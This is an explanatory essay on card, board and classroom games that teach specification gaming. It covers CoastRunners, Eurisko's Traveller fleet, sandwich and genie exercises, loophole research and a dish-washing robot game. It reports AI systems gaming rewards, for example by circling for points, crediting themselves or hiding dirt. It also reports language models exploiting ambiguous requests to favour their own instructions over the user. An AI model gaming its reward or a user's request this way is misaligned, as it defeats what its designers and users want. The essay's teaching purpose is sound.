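# Tabletop and classroom games that teach specification gaming and reward misspecification

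## What specification gaming is and what a game must show

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective of an artificial intelligence (AI) system while missing what its designers wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, reported a collection of about 60 examples from AI research and compared the behaviour to a student copying another's homework to get the marks without learning the material. Teachers, researchers and hobbyists have built card, board and role-play games that let people without technical training experience this failure. Some are unplugged activities, lessons that teach a computing idea without a computer. Few of the makers set out to teach this one lesson, and fewer have tested whether players learn it. Judging the games requires a fairly exact idea of the failure and of what a game must contain to show it.

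### The boat that did not finish the race

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about the video game CoastRunners. They had trained a program to play it by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. Most people think the point of CoastRunners is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the others. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress through it. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect success in the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

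The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

This story illustrates the basic terms. The *intended goal* is what the person who sets the task wants to happen, here a boat that finishes the race fast. An *agent* is whoever or whatever acts to raise the score, including a player at a table who stands in for a program. The *specification* is the written or coded statement of the task used to judge the agent. The game's score is a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal, and the *reward function* is the rule that gives the agent points for what it does or brings about, here a set number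 of points for each target. *Reward misspecification* is the designer's error of writing a reward function that does not match the intended goal. *Specification gaming*, which many researchers also call *reward hacking*, is the resulting behaviour, in which the agent scores highly under the specification without achieving the intended goal. Circling in the lagoon exploits a *loophole*, an action that the wording of a rule allows but its purpose does not.

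The error is easier to make than it looks afterwards. A score like this can work well enough for human players because, as OpenAI observed, the vast majority of them would try to complete the course anyway. The trained agent had only the points to guide it. More careful wording does not reliably prevent the problem either. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, designers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top. To rule this out, the designers would have had to add that the top face must be above the bottom face and that the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block, conditions that are obvious once someone has seen the flip.

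CoastRunners is a small, harmless case compared with the reward hacking that researchers report in AI systems of 2025 and 2026, but all its parts are easy to see, so it is a convenient standard for judging a game.

### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they describe as the first formal definition. Take two ways of behaving, A and B. Write J_proxy(A) for the total reward that A can expect to earn by the proxy, and J_true(A) for what A is worth by the true reward function, the one that captures the intended goal. The proxy can be gamed if the agent has available some A and B such that

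J_proxy(B) > J_proxy(A) and J_true(B) < J_true(A).

Some change in behaviour raises the proxy score but lowers the true one. Two rows of invented numbers are enough to show this.

| Behaviour | Points in the game (proxy) | Worth to the designer (true) |
|---|---|---|
| A: finish the race | 1,000 | 10 |
| B: circle in the lagoon | 1,200 | 0 |

An agent that learns only from the middle column moves from A to B and gains 200 points, but the designer loses all the value in the right-hand column, which is what the designer cares about. If the lagoon had been worth 900 points, the two behaviours would have ranked in the same order in both columns, and this loophole would not exist.

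Skalse and colleagues give a household example that would fit on a handful of cards. A robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the owner's instructions reward only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the first result at 1 and the second at 2. This proxy can be gamed. If the instructions reward the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, they are still incomplete, but they can't be gamed. A higher score means at least one more clean room among the two that count, and leaving the kitchen dirty can at most cancel that gain. Whether an incomplete specification can be gamed therefore depends on whether the things it leaves out can together outweigh something it rewards.

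Treating different values as equal has a similar effect. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts every room as 1 is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is no longer safe, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (2) above the kitchen (1), although they are really worth 2.5 and the kitchen 3.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may choose from all possible behaviours, including those that mix actions at random, a proxy is immune to gaming only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does or uselessly gives them all the same score. With a finite list of behaviours, there is always a proxy that differs from the true reward and is still immune to gaming. A card game in which each player picks one of a dozen plans has a finite list, so whether it contains a loophole depends on the numbers printed on the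 cards. A maker who wants players to find a loophole has to choose numbers that create one.

The definition concerns what is possible, so it counts any reversal, however slight and however unlikely the agent is to find it. Its inventors call it arguably too strict for this reason. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, cited by Skalse and colleagues, training on deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a weak learning algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and so stay closer to the intended behaviour than a strong one. Sometimes the proxy and the true reward rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. A game that shows players only the collapse would leave out why sensible people trusted the proxy.

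Goodhart's law is that a measure people try hard to raise tends to stop being a good guide to what they wanted from it. Skalse and colleagues trace the law to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart. It applies to school league tables and sales targets as much as to software, so a game can teach it without a computer.

### Bugs, misuse and wrongly learned goals

In specification gaming, an agent learns to score well by doing something its designer did not want. An ordinary bug can also cause unwanted behaviour, but it usually lowers the score as well. If a fault in the steering code drives the boat into the harbour wall, the boat loses both the race and the points. The distinction is less clear when an agent scores well by exploiting a bug. Krakovna and colleagues count among their examples a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and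 slid along the ground, which flaws in the simulated physics made possible. They argue that the bug matters less than the designer's false assumption about the world in which the task takes place, and that designers will also make such assumptions, without noticing, in tasks outside simulators.

Misuse also differs from specification gaming, because the harm lies in the intended goal. A player who wants the boat to ram its rivals, and trains it to do so, gets both what he asked for and what he wanted.

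Goal misgeneralisation is harder to distinguish from specification gaming. The reward function is correct, but the agent has learned a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training. For example, a boat that earns points only for crossing the finish line may learn to head east if the line always lies to the east on its practice courses, and keep heading east when a new course puts the line in the west. Both failures produce what researchers call a *misaligned AI*, a system that pursues something other than what its designers intended. They differ in score, because the boat in the lagoon earns more points than a boat that races as intended, while the boat that heads east on the new course earns none. The same check works in a tabletop game, where a player who carries a habit into a new round and loses points by it is showing goal misgeneralisation.

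### Eurisko and the Trillion Credit Squadron

Tabletop gaming had a famous case of specification gaming 35 years before CoastRunners. Over the July 4 weekend of 1981, players of the science-fiction game Traveller met in San Mateo, California, for a tournament called Trillion Credit Squadron. Each entrant had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of warships, under more than a hundred pages of rules about armour, engines, fuel and weapons. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University who had never played the game, entered a fleet he had developed with his program Eurisko.

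Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) explains how the program worked. He typed in 146 concepts from the game by hand and supplied a respectable starting fleet of twenty large ships, close to what most other entrants would bring. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old version and the new, compared winner and loser, and framed general design rules that favoured the winner. It repeated this process for some 1,300 hours of computing time. Every twelve hours or so, Lenat looked through the results, threw out rules he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the victory and the program with 40 per cent.

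The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons instead of one enormous gun. It won by attrition. In a typical battle, the opponent began with about 20 ships against Eurisko's 96. After one exchange of fire the count was 15 to 81, after two it was 11 to 70, and after four it was 1 to 46. Eurisko also kept a tiny, very agile ship that almost no enemy could hit. The idea came from a simulation in which a lifeboat outlived the rest of its fleet. Lenat never had to use this ship. In the final, he explained to his opponent that if he were losing, he could leave it alone in the front line, withdraw and repair all the others, and restart the battle as often as he liked. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

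One of Eurisko's smaller finds was a loophole in the rule for crew losses. A hit on a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and put 101 people on board. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough for the ship to fight unimpaired.

The organisers rewrote the rules and, according to Lenat, prohibited the repair of damaged ships, which took away most of the value of the unhittable one. Doug Housman, who ran some of the tournament play, drafted changes in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982). He proposed dropping repairs, giving every attack some chance against "impossible to hit" ships, and limiting the supply of missiles, which until then had weighed nothing and never run out. He complained of games that had gone on for 550 rounds without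 a result. He also listed tricks that he attributed to players in general, such as using robot pilots to get round the limit on pilots and buying weapons only to soak up damage. People were evidently gaming these rules without a computer's help, and by Lenat's account the runner-up in 1981 had a similar, if less extreme, fleet.

For the 1982 tournament, Eurisko produced nearly the opposite design, a fleet of mostly very fast ships with no armour, and won again. Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that the final rules had come out only about a week before the event, and that the organisers threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that Lenat withdrew. Much of this history rests on Lenat's word. Housman's draft supports the claim that missiles and ungainly "Rocks" had beaten the sleek warships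 people expected to win, but which special rules applied in which year remains uncertain. The hobbyist petedavies, who reviewed the published accounts some 35 years later, found that they disagreed about the rules and could not locate the 1982 fleet.

It is debatable whether this was cheating. Every ship was legal, and Lenat wrote that he aimed to win the tournament, not to break new ground in real warfare. The game designer Raph Koster takes the affair as a lesson for people who write rules. In *How David Beats Goliath*, he quotes Lenat's later defence that any finite set of rules is a very incomplete approximation of reality, and that the other entrants had been filling in the holes for themselves. But the organisers plainly wanted a different kind of contest, and Lenat himself admitted that most of Eurisko's discoveries were "unrealistic loopholes" with little application to real naval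 design.

The rulebook cannot settle the dispute, because the answer depends on the intended goal. If the goal was to win under the published rules, the fleet achieved it without gaming anything. If the rules were a stand-in for believable space combat, the fleet is as clear a case of specification gaming as the boat in the lagoon. Krakovna and colleagues find the same ambiguity in AI research. They place the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as Move 37, which astonished human experts and helped the Go-playing program AlphaGo win, and concede that they have no objective way to separate the two kinds of surprise.

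Eurisko itself contained a case of specification gaming that nobody disputes. The program scored the worth of each of its concepts and raised the score of any rule of thumb that had created valuable ones. Johnson relates that Lenat once saw a new rule's score keep climbing even though the rule did nothing useful. It looked for concepts that already had high scores and listed itself as their creator. Lenat had set up the score to find useful rules, so this was clearly not what he wanted.

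### Four parts to assign

The tournament had nobody in that position, and a teaching game needs somebody there. To show specification gaming and not merely clever play, a game has to assign four roles: writing the goal, pursuing it, keeping the score, and saying what was really wanted.

| Part | CoastRunners | Trillion Credit Squadron |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the goal | The game's makers, whose score OpenAI adopted | The authors of the rules |
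| Pursues it | The trained agent | Lenat, with Eurisko's designs |
| Keeps the score | The game's own software | The tournament officials, by the rulebook |
| Says what was really wanted | OpenAI's researchers | Nobody with agreed authority before play; the organisers afterwards, by changing the rules |

One person can hold several of these parts, and a printed card or a scoring table can fill one of them. The last is the easiest to leave out of a game. In chess or Monopoly, the rules define winning and nobody at the table wants anything further, so a player who finds a surprising route to victory has played well. If a teacher, a hidden card or another player supplies an intended goal separate from the score, the same move has two values, one in each column of the table of invented numbers, and the players can see when they differ. Players who know the intended goal from the start can notice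 themselves giving it up for points. If they learn it only in the *debrief*, the guided discussion after play that connects the game to the real subject, they play as the boat did, with only the score to guide them.

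## Games in which someone follows instructions too literally

In the simplest games, one player writes an instruction, another follows it literally, and the first rewrites it after seeing the result. The writer also knows what he wanted, so he fills two of the four parts, and nobody keeps score. Teachers use these games to introduce programming, and players of fantasy games and internet forums enjoy a livelier version with a genie. Both versions teach how much the wording of a request can differ from its purpose, which specification gaming depends on, though neither addresses specification gaming directly.

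### The sandwich

The classroom exercise is nearly always about making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. In a lesson plan from EdTech Magazine (2008), students write out the steps as homework and read them aloud the next day to the teacher, who plays the computer and does exactly what they say. In a version from Purdue University, students write in pairs and revise their instructions after a few demonstrations. If a step reads only "put on peanut butter", the teacher may set the whole jar on the bread. Purdue's *PBJ Algorithm Recording Sheet* has a space between the two drafts where students note what the tester did that they did not expect.

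Suppose a pair changes the step to "spread the peanut butter on the bread with a knife". The jar is still shut, so the teacher scrapes the knife along the lid. They add "open the jar" and "take out one slice of bread", and the teacher spreads the peanut butter along the crust. They add "on one flat side". The result is now close to a sandwich, and the class has learned how much an ordinary sentence leaves to the listener's good sense.

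The exercise needs almost no preparation and suits a wide range of ages. Scientific American has a version for the home, in which a volunteer tries to think like a robot. SERC's *Making a PB+J*, from a collection of teaching materials at Carleton College, describes a ten-minute version for first- and second-year university students, who tend to start with vague commands such as "open the bread". Many people know the exercise from a video by Josh Darnit, who asked his two children for instructions without warning them that he would take every word literally. PIAF's *Exact Instructions Challenge*, a teaching resource based on the video, compares the father to a computer's processor and the children to programmers who gradually improve their code.

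The father is a bit less like a program than the comparison suggests. "Put on peanut butter" doesn't require using the jar as a topping, and a real program would more likely stop at such a gap with an error message. The teacher has to pick one of several readings, and usually picks the one that will get a laugh. *Unplugged Activity*, from Microsoft's MakeCode platform for teaching programming, encourages the teacher to have some fun with it. It also recommends starting with the instructions that have the fewest steps, because their writers will have assumed the most about what the robot knows.

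The larger problem is that the exercise teaches a fix that does not work for specification gaming. The sandwich goes wrong because the instructions are vague, and it improves as they become more exact. The score in CoastRunners was precisely defined, and the boat still circled in the lagoon. Students may correctly learn that programming requires precise instructions, but they may well also conclude that a precise reward function is safe.

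*An Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Curriculum for Middle School Students* (Payne, 2019), from MIT, also has a sandwich lesson, but this one is about the goal behind the instructions. Pupils have five to ten minutes to write an algorithm, a set of steps that turns an input into an output, for the *best* peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They compare recipes with a partner and then fill the gap in the title "How to make the ____ PBJ" without using the word "best". Most choose something like "tastiest". The teacher tells pupils who included putting the ingredients away that they were optimising for tidiness. Pupils who cut the bread into shapes were optimising for playfulness or looks. The class then discusses whom Google's "best" search results benefit. In the next lesson, pupils list other people with an interest in the sandwich, such as parents, dentists and grocers, and use a grid of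 people and values to decide what the goal should be.

The lesson teaches that somebody has to choose an objective, a choice hidden by a word like "best". This step comes before the popular exact-instructions exercise, which Quartz noted a teacher could add, and nobody in the lesson itself carries out the recipes literally. One child quoted by Quartz asked, "Isn't this just my opinion?" Popular Science describes pupils at an online summer camp making the same discovery when they compared their sandwiches, and a later 50-minute version from Everyday AI keeps the emphasis on goals and the people they affect. In line with that emphasis, Quartz reports that a typical child at a week-long camp for 28 children could name 1.25 parties with a stake in YouTube at the start and 3.19 at the end. The lesson is useful preparation, since a player who can't say what the intended goal was won't notice when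 a score fails to measure it, but no one in the lesson scores well by the wrong standard.

### The genie

In wish games, a character with a will of its own takes the teacher's place. The idea comes from folklore. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) observe in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* that stories of mischievous spirits who trick people by misinterpretation are common enough to form their own genre. In the forum game Corrupt a Wish, each player grants the previous player's wish in a way that spoils it, then posts a new one. A player who wishes for endless cake might get a cake that he can never stop eating.

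Dungeons & Dragons has a spell called Wish that works in a similar way. Under the 2014 rules, a player can safely use it to copy a lesser spell. For anything more ambitious, the player states the wish as precisely as possible to the Dungeon Master, who referees the game and runs its imaginary world. The Dungeon Master may let the wish fail, grant only part of it, or add an unforeseen consequence that follows from its wording. The risk grows with the size of the wish. In the rulebook's example, a character wishes a villain dead and is moved forward to a time when the villain is no longer alive, which effectively takes the character out of the game.

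For example, suppose a girl wants to win the race at her school's sports day, fairly and with her friends watching. That is her intended goal, but she wishes for something that sounds close enough.

| Wording | How the genie grants it | Gap this wording closes | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I wish to be the fastest runner in my school." | Every faster runner breaks a leg. | None yet | She can move up because others get worse. |
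| First rewording: "I wish I could run 100 metres in 13 seconds." | She can, but only with a bull behind her. | Other runners' speed no longer matters. | The conditions under which she can do it |
| Second rewording: "... on a flat track, whenever I choose." | She can, and each run costs her a week in bed. | Bulls and steep hills | The cost to her body |
| Third rewording: "... and stay as healthy as I am now." | The genie uses a harmless drug that gets her banned from racing. | Injury and exhaustion | What she wanted the speed for |

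Each rewording mainly fixes the last disaster, as a patch for the flipped Lego block would. The wish gets longer but no closer to what she wants at sports day, because none of the four wordings mentions a race. Even if she wished to win the race fairly, the genie would look for a way to misinterpret "fairly".

Corrections to a wish have no natural stopping point, because the genie can invent any event that fits the words and the wisher can only check the ones she thinks of. Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot had only three rooms, so its owner could check all eight combinations of rooms it might clean against the instructions. A wish game conveys this problem better than the sandwich exercise, where four or five corrections are usually enough to produce a sandwich.

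### Why nobody needs training

Players of these games rarely need more than a sentence of explanation, and research on how people use loopholes suggests why. BOLD, a website on learning and child development, describes one of the experiences that led the psychologists Sophie Bridgers, Laura Schulz and Tomer Ullman to study the subject. Ullman told his five-year-old to put the phone down, and the boy put it down on the table and kept watching.

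*Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* (Murthy, Parece and colleagues, 2023) defines loopholes as intentional misunderstandings. The listener knows what the speaker means but acts on a less likely, still possible reading because it serves the listener's own goals. This definition is narrower than the sense of "loophole" that fits CoastRunners, where the agent need not know what anyone meant. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) breaks the skill of exploiting a loophole into four abilities. The listener must represent their own goals, infer the speaker's, recognise that the two conflict, and spot the ambiguity in the instruction.

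Children start using loopholes in instructions surprisingly early. Bridgers and colleagues surveyed 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. The parents reported that 60 per cent of the children used loopholes or had once done so, typically every few days to every few weeks. On average, the habit began at 5.6 years, peaked at 7.4 and faded at 9.3. These ages rely on parents' memories, and the last is based on only the 62 children who had stopped. Some parents dated the first loophole to age two, but the researchers think this was more likely honest confusion. Still, the examples are convincing. One child who was asked to do some reading read one sentence, and another who was told to stop jumping on "that couch" moved to the other one.

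The team then tested what people expect a loophole to achieve. They wrote nine stories about a parent's request, each with three endings in which the child obeyed, refused or found a loophole, and 55 adults each read one ending per story. On a scale from 0 to 3, the adults expected a loophole to cause 0.65 points less trouble than refusal and to seem 0.77 points funnier to the parent. In a pilot with 20 children aged 4 to 10, both the younger and the older half expected a loophole to cause less trouble than refusal. The gap looked wider among the older children, at 1.16 points against 0.61, but with so few children this difference could be due to chance. One child explained that the girl in the story was "doing what her mom said but not exactly what her mom meant".

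A larger project, *Learning Loopholes*, followed with 733 participants across four studies. In one, according to BOLD, 108 children aged 4 to 9 judged scenarios such as one in which a boy is told to get in the tub, climbs in while it is empty, and keeps playing with his toys. They expected him to get into more trouble than if he had obeyed but less than if he had refused. The four-year-olds saw no difference between a loophole and refusal, according to Scientific American's *Let Kids Be 'Little Lawyers'*. In another study, children invented loopholes on the spot. Their skill grew between ages five and seven, and by eight they could do it reliably. The size of that study is uncertain because BOLD reports 50 children and Scientific American reports 140.

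The closest thing to a wish game is an experiment with adults by Murthy and colleagues. They gave 52 people a definition of a loophole and three examples, then asked each person to invent loopholes for 12 situations. The researchers classified 77.4 per cent of the answers as loopholes. That is a high rate after perhaps a minute of instruction, and it supports the idea that a group of strangers can start playing right away. The results for children suggest that the role of the genie suits children of about eight and over, while children of five or six can already enjoy watching someone else play it.

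The research also indicates when people look for loopholes. Children in *Learning Loopholes* predicted that other children would use them more when their goals conflicted with the parent's. In an account that Bridgers and colleagues have proposed but not yet tested, a listener first works out what the speaker wants, foresees that complying will be unpleasant, and only then starts a "loophole search", weighing other possible readings by how useful they would be. People are also more inclined to use loopholes when open refusal would have bad consequences, which is why every situation in the experiment by Murthy and colleagues has a mother, boss, landlord or other superior giving the orders. The genie of the stories meets both conditions, because he resents his master and has to obey him. The sandwich teacher has no such conflict with the class and no reason to look for loopholes except to make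 the class laugh.

The tolerance that makes these games fun has limits. Bridgers and colleagues suggest that a child who is told to stop hitting his sister and starts kicking her might get into more trouble than one who goes on hitting. Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) report in *Skirting the Sacred* that a loophole looks worse when it involves a moral violation. A group that plays for laughs may therefore keep to harmless wishes, although the case for worrying about specification gaming rests largely on harmful ones.

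### Literalness, optimisation and ill will

The psychology explains why the games are easy to play, but it also reveals a problem with them. Players find loopholes by working out what the other person wants and then dodging it. The boat in CoastRunners did not do this. Murthy and colleagues insist that a program that games its task has not worked out the designer's intent and chosen to ignore it, and they compare calling such a program a cheat to calling a collapsed bridge lazy. The program maximises the function it has, and only the designer sees that this was the wrong function.

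Suppose the girl runs 100 metres in 16 seconds and wishes only for "a faster recorded time". Four ways of granting the wish would fit those words.

| Grant | Seconds cut from the recorded time (proxy) | Worth to her (true) |
|---|---|---|
| A year of good coaching | 2 | 8 |
| A drug that damages her heart | 4 | −6 |
| A stopwatch that runs at half speed | 8 | 0 |
| Slightly longer legs, and no friend ever speaks to her again | 1 | −10 |

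A purely literal servant has no reason to prefer any of the four grants, since each does what she said. He might provide the coaching because he thought of it first. An optimiser picks the grant with the highest number in the middle column, which is the stopwatch, and ignores the right-hand column. A malicious genie picks the grant with the lowest number in the right-hand column, so she loses her friends, even though that grant improves her time the least.

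The genie and the optimiser also respond differently to a better wish. If she rules out drugs and faulty stopwatches, the optimiser's best remaining choice is the coaching, which is what she would have wanted. The genie still takes away her friends, and will keep doing things like that as long as the wording allows any bad outcome. With an optimiser, she only has to worry about bad outcomes that score well. Wish games have a real weakness as a lesson about AI, because they make every gap in a specification look equally dangerous and suggest that somebody wants to do harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment of the outcome pump removes the malice. The pump is a device that only changes the probabilities of events. To get his aged mother out of a burning building, its user wishes for her to be as far from it as possible, and the building explodes and throws her body clear.

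The contrast between a scheming person and an indifferent program has blurred since Murthy and colleagues wrote. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* describes tests of language models whose instructions conflicted with a user's request. When the request was ambiguous, models chose the reading that suited their instructions, for example by taking "some" to mean one when the user probably meant more. This behaviour is much closer to that of the child with the phone than to that of the boat in the lagoon. It doesn't require ill will, however, since the models were favouring another goal they had been given, and nothing in the tests rewarded them for making the user worse off.

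A teacher can reply that the games need not teach the whole lesson, because a debrief can separate the three things. After the sandwich, she can ask whether the robot was trying to achieve anything. After the wishes, she can ask whether the genie would have done the same if he had not cared how the wisher felt, and then bring out a table like the one above. The reply is reasonable, and the questions take only five minutes, but these sources give little evidence that they work. The teacher on the SERC page has the impression that students come to see the need for precision, which concerns only literalness. Students using Purdue's sheet reflect in writing on their instructions, but this does not show whether they can tell a literal machine from an optimising one. The loophole experiments measured how people judge and invent loopholes, and were not meant to teach them about machines.

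A teacher could easily test whether players can tell a literal servant, an optimiser and a malicious genie apart by giving them a new wish and four possible grants, with both columns of numbers filled in, and asking which grant each would choose. Players who expect the optimiser to pick the cruellest grant are wrongly attributing the genie's malice to it.

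## Games in which one side writes the reward and the other exploits it

A fairly small change turns a wish game into a game about specification gaming. The wisher becomes a developer who writes a reward function, and the genie becomes a robot that earns points under it. The robot's side finds an exploit, the developer's side amends the reward, and they repeat the process. This is the most direct form of teaching game, but examples are scarce. University students in Barcelona invented one about washing dishes. A better-documented game for schools also alternates between finding flaws and fixing them, but its players write instructions for a seven-year-old instead of a reward.

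### The dish-washing robot

The Barcelona game comes from twelve students, nine studying data science at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya and three studying philosophy at the Universitat de Barcelona. Mediavilla Southwood, Pons Echevarria and colleagues describe it in an undated article, *AI Alignment*. They cite news reports from March 2024 and refer to events of the previous winter by month without giving the year, so they almost certainly wrote the article later in 2024.

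Students on the data science course played the game. Some played a domestic robot that had to clean dishes, and others played its developers. On its turn, the robot's side proposed an "attack", meaning a way to collect the reward without washing up properly. The developers then changed the reward function to stop it. For example, if the developers reward a kitchen with no dirt in view, the robot can stack the dirty dishes under clean ones. If they also require every dish to lie separately on the counter, the robot can turn the dirty ones face down.

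Six groups played and produced few distinct ideas, with many proposals recurring across groups. Most involved hiding dirt by stacking the dishes, turning them over or painting over the stains. The students class these as *partially observed goals*, one of the sources of reward hacking listed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. The sensors cover only part of the kitchen, so dirt they miss does not affect the reward. Players found other kinds of exploits harder to devise, but the students describe one in which a robot rewarded for each dish it cleans dirties more dishes so that it can clean them.

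These categories overlap. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also lists Goodhart's law, and painting over a stain illustrates that law just as well, because a dish that looks clean usually is clean until somebody tries to make it look clean. The dominance of hidden dirt therefore depends partly on how the students sorted the proposals, and they published no counts.

Players at a table may be unable to find some kinds of exploit. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes an agent that discovers a buffer overflow (a software memory error) in its reward function and uses it to get an enormous reward. The dish-washing equivalent would be a robot that resets its own points counter, but a group that has never seen a counter is unlikely to think of this.

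The students think the answers were repetitive because people find it hard to imagine other ways of doing a routine task. This is a little at odds with the experiment by Murthy and colleagues, in which adults invented loopholes for a dozen situations with little trouble. However, those adults were working with ambiguous requests from people they might want to evade, such as a boss or a mother. A clean dish is not very ambiguous, and a robot has no obvious reason to shirk. Hiding the dirt may come to mind first because people have seen others do it. Because the game has only one chore, it is impossible to tell whether the players lacked ideas about specification gaming in general or only about dishes.

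The students who ran the game were its only observers, and they did not measure whether players learned anything. Their report is decent evidence that undergraduates can play the game, but weak evidence for anything else. The instruction that developers bring the robot's behaviour closer to *human methods* may also have misled the players, because that is a different aim from getting the dishes clean. A robot that cleaned the dishes with steam would not meet that aim, even though it did what its owner wanted.

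### Ten dishes, three of them dirty

Mediavilla Southwood and colleagues don't mention scoring the exploits. Scores would help, because a trick is specification gaming only if it earns more reward than honest work does.

Suppose a household has ten dishes, three of them dirty. The owner gets 1 point for each dish that is actually clean and loses half a point for the hot water used in each wash. Washing the three dirty dishes gives the owner 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 points. The robot has time for ten washes, and its score always includes the deduction for water.

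The developers begin by giving 1 point for each dish that looks clean to a camera above the counter. Washing the three dirty dishes scores 8.5, which is also its true value. A robot that turns them face down instead uses no water and scores 10, but leaves the owner with seven clean dishes. Hidden dirt of this kind dominated in Barcelona.

To stop this, the developers replace the camera with a sensor in the drain that detects dirt, and give 1 point for each wash that removes some. Turning dishes over now earns nothing. Washing only the three dirty dishes earns 3 points minus 1.5 for water, or 1.5. A robot that smears food on the seven clean dishes and then washes all ten earns 10 − 5 = 5. Every dish ends up clean, but the robot has used enough water for ten washes, so the result is worth only 5 to the owner.

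This second failure is called the *cobra effect*, after a possibly legendary story about colonial India in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. As Mediavilla Southwood and colleagues tell it, the authorities then stopped the bounty, the breeders released their snakes, and the country had more cobras than before.

The developers now keep the point for each wash but subtract 1 point for each dish the robot dirties. The smearing trick earns 5 − 7 = −2, so honest washing is the best choice again.

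| Reward function | Score for honest washing (worth 8.5 to the owner) | Score for the exploit | Worth of the exploit to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per dish that looks clean | 8.5 | 10, by turning three dishes face down | 7 |
| 1 point per wash that removes dirt | 1.5 | 5, by dirtying seven dishes and washing all ten | 5 |
| The same, less 1 point per dish dirtied | 1.5 | −2, by the same trick | 5 |

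Washing a smeared dish earns the robot 1 point and loses it half a point for water, so smearing raises its score as long as the penalty is under half a point per dish. With a penalty of a quarter of a point, the robot would still score 5 − 1.75 = 3.25 by smearing, compared with 1.5 without smearing. A penalty of a full point cancels the reward for the wash, so taking a dish from clean to dirty and back again earns nothing even before the points for water are subtracted.

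This cancelling has a counterpart in machine learning. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind trace some reward misspecification to *reward shaping*, which means rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it. Shaping makes some tasks easier to learn, but it can change which behaviour scores best unless the rewards are "potential-based". Roughly, the designer gives each situation a value, here the number of clean dishes, and rewards the agent only for changes in that value. The targets in CoastRunners lacked this property, so the boat could return to where it had started and gain points each time.

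The penalty works only if something detects the smearing. A robot that can dirty the dishes out of range of every sensor earns 5 again.

Calculating scores also lets players rule out proposals that are not exploits. A robot team might suggest smashing the three dirty dishes. Broken dishes do not look clean, so under the first reward function smashing them scores 7 and washing them scores 8.5, and a robot that maximizes points would not smash them. If the developers had taken away a point for each dirty dish in view, smashing them would score 0 and washing them −1.5, so smashing would be an exploit. Without scores, a group can easily accept the suggestion in both cases because it sounds like something a bad robot would do.

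### Defend the Room

826 National, a US network of writing centres for young people, publishes a game in which everyone plays both sides. Julius Panoriñgan wrote it as the last of eight sessions on coding and writing for grades 5 to 8, roughly ages 10 to 14. The session page lists conditionals, collaboration and the use of a failsafe among its aims and does not mention AI. The game teaches how hard it is to foresee every case that a rule will meet, a difficulty that specification gaming depends on.

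In the slides for 826 National's *Winning Instructions* (2022), you have 15 minutes to write instructions for your seven-year-old cousin Bob. It is your mother's birthday, and you have to leave the house for an hour to finish a secret project. While you are out, Bob will keep her out of your bedroom and hide your absence. He does exactly what you tell him and panics if something happens that his instructions don't cover. A deliberately bad sample has Bob tell your mother that everything is fine and, if she seems puzzled, scream at her not to go in there.

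Classmates then act as friendly hackers, each writing a scenario that the others may not have anticipated. In the sample scenario, your mother calls that the waffles are ready, Bob loves waffles, and you fail to come downstairs. Players earn 1 point for each set of instructions that their scenario defeats and 1 for each scenario that their own instructions handle, then take five to ten minutes to revise. In the next round they write attacks for Mallory, Bob's clever older sister, who wants to spoil the surprise and might, for example, tell your mother that she can't find you. A successful attack earns 5 points and a successful defence 10. Finally, your grandmother arrives and insists on seeing you, and any instructions that still work earn 20 points.

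The worksheet for 826 National's *Defend the Room* has space for three classmates in the first round, so a player can earn at most 6 points in that round. A player can earn up to 15 more against Mallory and 20 against the grandmother. Of these 41 points, 33 are for surviving. Players award the points themselves, with some help from their classmates and a reminder in the first round that a doubtful case probably did not pass. The easiest way to score high is therefore to be generous about what counts as survival. This is a small case of reward misspecification, and a teacher could ask in the debrief whether anybody noticed it.

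### A rule under attack and a reward under optimisation

Both games alternate between attack and repair, but the attacker has a different relation to the system in each. Mallory is outside the system and wants it to fail. Bob has no goal of his own and would follow better instructions as readily as bad ones. In the dish game, the robot is the system, and the developers' rule also determines what it tries to do.

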